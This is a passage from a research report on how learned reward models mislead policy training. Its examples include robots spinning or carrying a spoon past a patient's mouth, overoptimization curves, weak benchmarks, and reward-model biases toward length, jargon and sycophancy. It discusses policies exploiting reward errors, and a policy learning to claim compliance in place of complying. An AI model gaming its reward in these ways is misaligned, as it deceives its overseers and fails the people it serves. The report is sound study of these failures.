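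A policy's success or failure is therefore not enough to show whether the reward model is accurate. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, examined benchmarks in which a policy learns only from recorded behaviour. On many of them, replacing every reward with zero or another constant worked about as well as using the true rewards, or better. Success on these benchmarks depended mostly on the quality of the recordings.

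### Three tasks with correct labels

Tien and colleagues designed their study of causal confusion to avoid attributing failures of policy training to the reward model. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded it while replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. The largest dataset pairs each of 324 recordings with every other, giving 52,326 preference pairs. Another 60 recordings supplied 1,770 test pairs. For each task, they then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies with both rewards.

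| Measure | Reaching a target | Feeding a patient | Scratching an itch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's test accuracy | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, policy trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success, policy trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned score of the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned score of the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
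| True reward of the first policy | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True reward of the second policy | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the bad policy above the good one. The fault therefore lay in the reward model rather than in policy training, which had found behaviour that earned a high learned score.

The same check produced a different result for Half Cheetah, a simulated runner. With the largest dataset, the reward model was 99.7% accurate, and the policy trained on it succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. But the reward model scored the better policy at 816 and the worse one at 191, so the failure came mainly from policy training. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input.

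More data helped only in some tasks. As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success in feeding rose from 5.7% to 43.7% and then 60.3%, but success in scratching never exceeded 1.3%.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it also gave a small positive weight to joint speed, because speed and reward were slightly positively correlated in the recordings. Spinning raised the speed so far above anything in the data that, despite its small weight, it outweighed everything else in the score.

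### How the spoon ends up behind the head

In the feeding task, part of the true reward is minus the distance between the spoon and the patient's mouth. Let d be the spoon's position on a front-to-back line through the mouth, negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. Along this line, this part of the true reward is −|d|, but the reward model learned something close to d.

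| Spoon position (illustrative) | d | True reward, −\|d\| | Learned reward, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | +20 | −20 | +20 |

1. The expert approaches from the front, and so do most of the recordings, including the clumsy ones. In nearly all of the data d is negative, and −|d| and d are the same number.
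2. A reward model that uses d therefore ranks nearly all the training pairs correctly. The test pairs come from the same kind of recordings, so it ranks those correctly too.
3. The function d is also simpler to learn. It rises at a constant rate, whereas −|d| must change direction at the mouth. When Tien and colleagues measured how the learned reward responded to this input, they found a nearly constant upward slope.
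4. Policy training moves the spoon towards the mouth, which raises both rewards. Past the mouth, the true reward falls but the learned reward keeps rising, so the policy carries on towards the back of the head and beyond.

The reward model in this example uses the position of the spoon incorrectly, although that position is relevant to the task and all the labels are correct. The recordings contained too few cases that could have exposed this error.

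### Factors that made the failures worse

Tien and colleagues varied several parts of the set-up to find out which ones mattered.

**Irrelevant features.** In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied, but the reward model also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing these extra inputs greatly improved the policy, and the improvement grew almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing irrelevant inputs did not bring a similar improvement in the feeding task, where the main error involved a relevant input.

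Making the reward model larger helped consistently only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. One comparison used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is zero for a perfect match, to measure how far the learned rewards were from the true one. The larger network was closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the behaviour used to train the reward models (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the behaviour produced during policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

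**Noisy labels.** The researchers used four of B-Pref's departures from perfect labelling, leaving out ties. Randomness mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. In feeding, EPIC showed the same reversal as for the larger network. The reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained on perfect labels on the training behaviour (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the policy's behaviour (0.164 against 0.130). Adding more noisy pairs seemed to make the policy worse, even though the error rate stayed the same. This may be because random errors average out only for behaviour that the training pairs cover, leaving the scores elsewhere to chance.

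**Missing information.** When the reward model for feeding had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4.0% of attempts. With full information, it succeeded in 97.3%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts without observing the food, so the missing information harmed the reward model more than the policy. The 97.3% is much higher than the 60.3% in the main experiment, which suggests that the feeding result is sensitive to details of the set-up.

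**Complicated goals.** A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model's inputs included all the measurements needed to determine this, but more data, a larger network and fewer irrelevant inputs did not produce a policy that could scratch. Adding one input that recorded whether a scratch had just happened greatly improved performance.

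Tien and colleagues tried two repairs, which also failed. The first penalised policies for moving away from the behaviour in the training data, as estimated by a second network. No penalty strength they tried improved the policies, apparently because the policies could exploit errors in the second network as well. The second repair was to collect new labels during policy training. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 recordings of the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The policies still performed poorly, even though the reward model's test error remained very low.

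Retraining worked better for Wolf and colleagues' language models, but mainly when each round restarted from the original policy. Tien and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, which may partly explain the difference, though they describe their test as preliminary.

### Choosing better comparisons

If the recordings contain a few cases that separate the real goal from a shortcut, asking about those cases should help. One common method is to train several reward models and pick the pairs of clips they disagree on most. If a share p of the models scores the first clip higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split. Shin and colleagues found that this worked better than the alternatives they tried, and Lee and colleagues also had good results with uncertain pairs on the four-legged robot. Neither study was designed around a misleading feature.

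In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks around such features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In good recordings, the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, so still water predicts success, but the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. They limited poor recordings to 10% of the data because failures are often too costly to collect in practice.

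Their method, IMPEC, builds a ranked list instead of collecting separate pairs. It picks the recording whose place in the list would be most informative for the reward model, then finds that place by asking for comparisons with recordings already in the list. Finding a place among 29 recordings takes about five questions and yields 29 labels, because a recording preferred to the tenth in the list must also be preferred to everything below the tenth. On the four simpler tasks, each method had 300 questions. IMPEC used half on random pairs and half on ranking, while the ordinary method used all 300 on random pairs. On the other two tasks, each method had 600 questions.

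| Task | Average return, random pairs | Average return, IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava with a moving goal | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetching a key | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Going to a door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

With five runs per task, only one of these differences is clear. In a separate test of 25 runs each, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times, a difference that could also be due to chance. Each reward model learned either the real goal or the shortcut, a split that the averages don't show. The ordinary method still failed in some runs with 900 comparisons, and it needed 1,500, five times as many as IMPEC, to match IMPEC's consistency.

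Choosing individual pairs by how informative they were expected to be did no better than choosing at random. One possible reason is that reward models that have all learned the same shortcut agree with one another, so disagreement between them can't be used to find the pairs that would correct them. Chen and colleagues warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to noise. A single wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong part of the list, and every label derived from that position may then be wrong.

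No method of choosing pairs can help if none of the recorded pairs separates the shortcut from the goal. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using a robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube was always the same colour. On the task of picking up the cube, an ordinary reward model was 98.0% accurate with the familiar colours and 54.0% accurate after the researchers swapped them. When it worked from camera images, its accuracy with swapped colours was 16.7%, so it was mostly choosing by colour.

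The remedy was to attach a reason to each label, in this case "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, and the reward model turns the robot's behaviour into another list, φ. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder:

part matching the reason = [(φ · ψ) / ‖ψ‖²] × ψ

Training then requires the matching part to account for the preference and pushes the rest to give both clips the same score. In the version with direct measurements of the scene, accuracy with swapped colours was 82.0%, compared with 60.0% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same two tasks. It was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the labels included reasons. Policies trained on the new rewards also succeeded more often. But the script always supplied a correct reason, whereas a person or an AI judge might give a reason that was not what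 decided the choice. The larger cube was also red in one training task and blue in the other, which gave the method some evidence that colour did not determine the preference.

### How far the results carry over to language models

The failure rates themselves do not carry over to language models. Tien and colleagues' reward models were tiny networks with two hidden layers, trained on a short list of measurements, and were not built on a pretrained language model. The robot policies in the main experiments were also trained without a KL penalty to constrain them.

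Robot data may also have larger gaps. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models for robots give scores that are too high because failures are expensive to record and developers often filter them out, whereas bad text is abundant and cheap. They tested three recent reward models on videos of real robots that people had ranked. The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52–62% for using tools. In one video, a robot lifted a lid as instructed but knocked the lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models still gave high scores.

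Including many bad examples is not enough, though. The recordings in the feeding task ranged from expert to random behaviour but contained few cases with the spoon behind the head. A text dataset can have the same problem if it contains many bad answers but few of the kind that a policy will later learn to produce.

Similar failures occur with much larger networks. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 252-million-parameter robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using public reward models that score camera images. Before this training, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%.

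| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Task completion, measured by the simulator | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Judged by success rate alone, training with Robometer would have seemed to work. Robometer also looked accurate overall, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but it scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer, and to 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

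A rule from Shapira and colleagues' account of sycophancy explains this result. Weak optimization makes a behaviour more common if its average reward is above the starting policy's overall average. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, but 0.32 across all attempts because most failures achieved very little. Training therefore replaced ineffective attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues used the rule in nine experiments to predict whether the learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than the true one, and all nine predictions were correct. They made seven of them before training. The rule is not specific to robots, so it should also hold for text whenever a plausible but wrong answer scores far above the policy's typical answer.

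Direct evidence from text is more limited. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the same causal analysis to language models, with length and style as the irrelevant features. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) includes a small experiment that closely resembles the feeding task. Each question lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the right answer is the odd one out. If all the training questions contain four fruits, "choose whatever is not a fruit" is always correct in training. Reward models trained on a single category this way often did no better than guessing on the others. A modified reward model could also find the odd one out in a new category once unlabelled questions from that category were added to its training data.

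## What accuracy on preference pairs predicts about the trained policy

A reward model's accuracy is an average over the test pairs, so a mistake that affects few of them hardly lowers it. Policy training can then make the outputs it misjudges common, as happened when a simulated robot arm spun instead of reaching its target.

Suppose a language model invents a source in one response out of 200, and developers test a reward model on pairs of the language model's responses. About 1% of the pairs contain a response with an invented source. The reward model scores these responses 1, although their true reward is −1. It ranks all other responses correctly, and their learned and true rewards are close enough to 0 to treat as 0. The reward model is therefore wrong only on the pairs that contain an invented source, and its accuracy is about 99%.

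| Optimization | Responses with an invented source |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| Best of 16 | 7.7% |
| Best of 256 | 72% |
| Optimal policy, β = 1 | 1.3% |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.2 | 43% |
| Optimal policy, β = 0.1 | 99% |

Retesting the reward model on the new policy's responses would not always reveal the problem. At β = 0.2, about half of the new pairs would contain exactly one response with an invented source, and accuracy would drop to 51%. At β = 0.1, both responses in almost every pair would have invented sources, and accuracy would return to 98% if the reward model still ordered those pairs correctly.

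### When low error guarantees a good policy

A small reward error on the test data guarantees a small loss in true reward if the policy stays close to that data. Let ε be the average absolute difference between learned and true reward on the test responses, and consider only policies that make no response more than C times as likely as it is in the test data. Among these, the policy with the highest learned reward has a true reward at most 2Cε below the best. This shortfall is called the policy's regret.

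The proof starts from the fact that each response's error counts at most C times as much under any of these policies as in the test data. The average error under each policy is therefore at most Cε, so the learned reward can overrate the chosen policy by at most Cε and underrate the best policy by at most Cε.

In the example, ε is 0.01, because 0.5% of the responses have an error of 2. With C = 16, the theorem guarantees a regret of at most 0.32. A policy that produces only invented sources requires C = 200, which raises the limit to 4. That limit guarantees nothing, because rewards in the example range from −1 to 1 and regret therefore can't exceed 2.

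If C has no limit, a reward model with any nonzero error ε, however small, can still lead to a very bad policy. This can happen when the model gives its highest scores to a bad kind of response that is rare enough in the test data, and optimization is strong enough to reach that kind. Accuracy guarantees even less than ε because it ignores the size of each error.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove related results for best-of-N. Their upper bound on regret depends on N, on the reward model's squared error and on how well samples from the starting policy cover the best responses. They also prove that regret can grow as N increases. Even with the best choice of N, the guaranteed regret bound shrinks only with the cube root of the squared error, so reducing the squared error by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the bound by a factor of about 10.

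These results concern the end point of optimization, and a policy in training may take a long time to reach rare responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, where each response affects the training update in proportion to its probability. If the learned and true rewards differ only on responses that are rare enough at the start, training on either reward gives nearly the same policy for a fixed length of time. But the proof requires these responses to be exponentially rarer as training time increases, so the result offers little protection in long training runs.

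### How the true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this process in language models. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these synthetic labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each.

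Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Two curves fitted the change in gold reward:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

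With larger reward models, the gold reward peaked higher and declined less afterward. A KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence and acted much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors in the learned score cannot by themselves explain the decline in gold reward. Suppose the learned score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then the gold reward rises on average by half as much as the learned score, and never falls. A decline requires another kind of error, such as a preference for length that is harmful only for extremely long responses.

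With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Training four times on the same pairs did not change the gold reward, while training once on four times as many pairs raised it substantially. The researchers suspected that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. They found only weak evidence for this, but it gives some support to held-out tests when all the labels and responses come from the same sources.

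They found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in which the greatest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The best of n draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations. M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, so they cannot help a policy find anything better than the best of about 2M draws. A policy with KL divergence K can do about as well as the best of exp(K) draws. Whichever limit is lower determines the gain. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify an increase of about 2.3 in the KL divergence.

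To test the formula, researchers had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then optimized against the trained models with best-of-N and by reweighting sampled responses to imitate the optimal policy. With consistent labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward, and it still explained about 95% when random errors reversed a third of the labels. Plain log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M did not fit.

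In practice, extra data has steeply diminishing returns. These peaks are also optimistic, because the researchers used the gold reward to choose the best N, which a developer without access to that reward cannot do. Their theory also assumes that each response's reward is independent of all others, so it leaves out shortcuts, which affect many responses at once.

### Consistent and noisy simulated labels

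Whether overoptimization appears can depend on how noisy the labels are. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared three sources of labels for training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions: crowd workers, GPT-4 with a single prompt, and 13 simulated annotators made from different models and prompts. The simulated annotators had 25% of their labels flipped at random to imitate human inconsistency.

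Win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued when the labels came from people or from the noisy annotators, but they did not fall when the labels came from GPT-4 alone. In further tests, the decline was strongest with the 13 annotators and random label flips combined, but it also seemed to occur with flips alone. The dataset had only about 10,000 pairs, so random errors had little chance to average out.

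However, the gold reward fell in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments even though their labels were perfectly consistent. Their reward models were smaller than AlpacaFarm's, and their optimization may have gone further. In the GPT-4 comparison, GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judged the resulting policies, so a policy that learned to exploit biases in GPT-4's judgments would have looked like an improvement.

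Dubois and colleagues partly addressed this by asking people to judge some of the policies against an older OpenAI model.

| Policy | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44% |
| PPO with noisy simulated labels | 43% |
| PPO with GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| PPO with human labels | 55% |

GPT-4's labels produced a real improvement, about half as large as the one from human labels. The noisy simulation produced none, even though it reproduced the rise and fall seen with human labels better than GPT-4's labels did. So a simulation can be good for studying overoptimization but a poor source of training data.

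### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, where the responses come from other models rather than the policy they plan to train. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

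The benchmark predicted best-of-N performance well. The researchers had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average score of the responses it chose. Best-of-16 is a mild form of optimization, and every reward model chose from the same responses.

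The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with each of 17 reward models. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. The researchers reported results for the best checkpoint from each run, which would have hidden any later decline from overoptimization.

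Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced poor policies because they started from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy did, or were trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO training. Either mismatch significantly reduced performance. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

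*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why the right reward model depends on the policy. A policy learns from the size of the differences between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. A reward model that gives three responses scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, in the correct order, is perfectly accurate but gives the policy almost no incentive to change. The strength of that incentive depends on how much the scores vary over the responses the policy is likely to produce. The same reward model can give one policy's typical responses clearly different scores and another's nearly equal scores.

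They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousandth as large, this minimum time is ten times as long. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, trained in infinitely small steps, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that is almost completely inaccurate. These theorems concern training speed, not regret, so a reward model that makes training slow might still lead to a good policy eventually. Malik and colleagues did not test whether low variance caused the poor results with mismatched reward models.

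### Errors that harm, do nothing or help

Shang and colleagues go further and argue that some errors in the reward help the policy. In their simplified setting, the score that determines a response's probability changes at a speed of

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.82. The mediocre response then gains about 89 times as fast as the best one because it is much more common. The policy soon produces it almost every time and has little chance to find the best response. If the reward model mistakenly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy would move directly towards the best one.

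The formula divides errors into several kinds:

- **Harmful.** The reward model scores a bad response above the best one, or scores it high enough above average that the policy gets stuck there.
- **Harmless.** The reward model gives the wrong score to a response that is very rare or that scores below the policy's average anyway.
- **Helpful.** The reward model gives a low score to a common, mediocre response that would otherwise hold the policy back.

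In Luo and colleagues' work, attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer scored far above the average attempt, which is an example of a harmful error.

Hand-written rewards can create the same problem. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other and each earned half the reward, the policy sometimes learned only the easy one. In such cases, rewarding only responses that satisfied both constraints could work better. When the constraints were about equally easy at the start, both reward schemes tended to work well.

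The researchers used this analysis to adjust the accuracy measure so that it ignores a mistake if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

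Benchmarks for personal preferences give similar results. In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the preferred response meets a particular user's needs and the rejected one does not. The researchers ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and compared this ranking with the quality of the responses each produced when paired with a small Qwen policy.

| Study | Use of the reward models | Number of reward models | Relation to benchmark accuracy |
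|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best of 16 | 113 | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | Rough signal among weak models only |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, four policies | 13 | Rank correlation below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Ma and colleagues | Best of 16 | 6 | Rank correlation of 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | Rank correlation of 0.37 |

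Ma and colleagues call their correlations strong, partly because another measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, exceeded 0.9. With six models, however, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. They calculated narrow error margins for each reward model's accuracy from the roughly 1,000 pairs in each category, but this does not make the correlation more certain, because it still compares only six models. With 13 models the threshold is about 0.56, so Shang and colleagues' results are also compatible with no relationship.

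The evidence that accuracy predicts performance is therefore much stronger for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning. Accuracy seems useful for ruling out very weak reward models before policy training, but these studies don't support using it to choose among good ones.

### How a benchmark can flatter a reward model

A reward model's benchmark score is too high when the benchmark contains the same shortcut as the training data, such as the style of a model whose answers are always labeled as preferred.

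*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a way to search for such shortcuts automatically. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps a pattern only if it is associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. On RewardBench 2, it found several such patterns.

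The researchers did not test whether reward models use those patterns, and a pattern in the data does not necessarily affect a model. In a test on sentence pairs, they edited ten such patterns out of the text while keeping its meaning. The edits changed BERT's predictions for nine of the patterns, but changed the predictions of RoBERTa, a similar classifier, for only six.

Reward models can also score well without doing the intended task because of how developers construct the test pairs. For the personalised benchmark, a language model wrote the preferred response with a list of the user's needs and the rejected response with instructions to avoid them. Although Ma and colleagues say that the two differ only in how well they suit the user, their human raters gave the preferred responses in one category an average of 4.97 out of 5 for general helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. A reward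 model could therefore do better than chance without any information about the user. Most of the models they tested without that information did, and the best reached 76%.

A benchmark can also credit a right choice made for a wrong reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied this in AI judges, which can state their reasons. They took comparisons that people had explained in writing and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points. They asked 19 language models to choose a response in each comparison and list their five main reasons, then measured how many of the human points each list contained. Even a broad reason could match only one point.

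OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini gave nearly 50% fewer of the reasons that humans gave. In one comparison, the user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both judges correctly chose response B. o3 cited response A's violation of the limit, while o3-mini cited, in B's favor, its emojis and its description of itself as "Under 100 Characters". A policy trained on o3-mini's judgements could learn to claim to have followed instructions instead of following them.

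Training a judge only to make the right choice made its reasons worse. The share of the points made by humans that it also gave fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the researchers also rewarded reasons that matched the humans', the judge gave 37% of the humans' points. Both judges made the right choice about equally often during training, so accuracy on the training task did not distinguish them. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark, the judge rewarded for both choices and reasons was right 82.0% of the time, and the judge rewarded only for choices was right 75.7% of the time.

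The difference also affected the policies. Wang and colleagues used each judge as the reward model for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen policy. On creative writing, the policy trained with the judge that had learned from reasons scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the other. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error. They do not report repeating the policy training, and a judge's stated reasons may not have determined its choice. An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, so researchers cannot apply this test to it directly.

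### What a useful accuracy test needs

The test should pair responses from the policy that developers intend to train with responses from the same policy after optimization. In the example of invented sources, the reward model was 98% accurate on pairs from the policy trained at β = 0.1, but it would be wrong almost 99% of the time on pairs that matched one of that policy's responses with one from the starting policy. Developers who retrain the reward model between rounds need new labels anyway, and they can use some of them for this test.

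Before training the policy, developers can check the responses that the reward model scores highest. Among 1,000 responses from the starting policy in the example, about five would contain invented sources, and the reward model would score those highest. A random sample of 100 pairs would contain only one such response on average.

Evaluators should also measure accuracy separately for each kind of response, with enough pairs of each kind to give a reliable estimate. Two hundred pairs of one kind give a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, however rare that kind is in ordinary use. The largest share of pairs should go to plausible but wrong responses that score above the policy's average, because training is likely to make them more common. Some pairs should put a known shortcut in conflict with quality, for example by matching a short correct answer with a long wrong one. The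 labels should come from people or from checks that do not share the training judge's biases.

Finally, developers need to know how far apart the scores are on the policy's own responses, since the policy learns slowly when the reward model ranks responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Even a test with all these features needs to be checked against trained policies. Researchers can use best-of-N to compare 113 reward models on one set of sampled responses, but each comparison with PPO requires another training run, which is probably why the PPO evidence comes from so few models.

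## Finding a bias in a reward model and removing it

Counterfactual testing shows whether a reward model favours a feature. Researchers change only that feature in a response and check whether the score changes. Zhang and colleagues used this method to test for formatting bias.

The test can mislead because a language model usually makes the change and rarely changes only one thing. To demonstrate this in *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, although the first letter should make no difference to the score. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that the opening vowel lowered the score by 2 points, but correcting the typos may have caused some or all of the rise.

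Their solution is to rewrite the response twice and ignore the original:

effect of the feature = average of (score of the rewrite with the feature − score of the rewrite without it)

In the example, GPT-4o rewrote its own version to begin with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero, which is correct. Both versions had passed through GPT-4o, so neither had typos. As the researchers added more typos to the original reviews, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

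The method works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score does not depend on the feature under test. Correcting typos meets the first condition, but other changes may not. A model may add facts when it lengthens a response and remove them when it shortens one, so the second rewrite would not cancel this difference.

Reber and colleagues measured the effect of length on scores from several leading reward models of the time. The effect was much smaller when they used two rewrites than when they compared the average scores of long and short responses. They suggest that much of the reported length bias came from faulty measurement. This kind of test also needs a comparison with human preferences, because people may like the feature too.

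### Five features and their source in the training data

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A vague response makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote responses to 100 questions twice, and three people judged each resulting pair. The researchers then tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data.

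They measured skew, which is how often a reward model preferred the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice conflicted with the human majority. The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people did so about as often, so this was not a bias relative to people. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models chose the version with jargon far more often than people did, even though they chose it in fewer than half of the pairs.

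Overall, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had similar problems. They preferred the more sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Labels from these judges could therefore pass on a preference for sycophancy.

To find where the preferences came from, the researchers checked 2,500 Skywork training pairs for each feature. When only one response had the feature, they recorded which response was labelled as better. The structured response won 65.5% of such pairs, and the response with jargon won 54.4%. If the responses differed in no other way, the Bradley–Terry model would assign a bonus of 0.64 for structure and 0.18 for jargon. With β = 0.1, even the smaller bonus would multiply the odds of jargon by about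 six.

On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the features nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations. Because the signs are opposite, the reward models on average favoured features that people slightly disliked.

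The training labels explain only part of this difference. They slightly favoured jargon, whereas people who judged the rewritten pairs clearly disliked it. The researchers suggest that people notice a feature more when little else differs between the responses. The rewrites may also have changed more than the intended feature. To make a response vague, for example, GPT-4o had to cover more aspects of the topic in less detail, which changes the content as well as the style.

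### Training on counterfactual pairs

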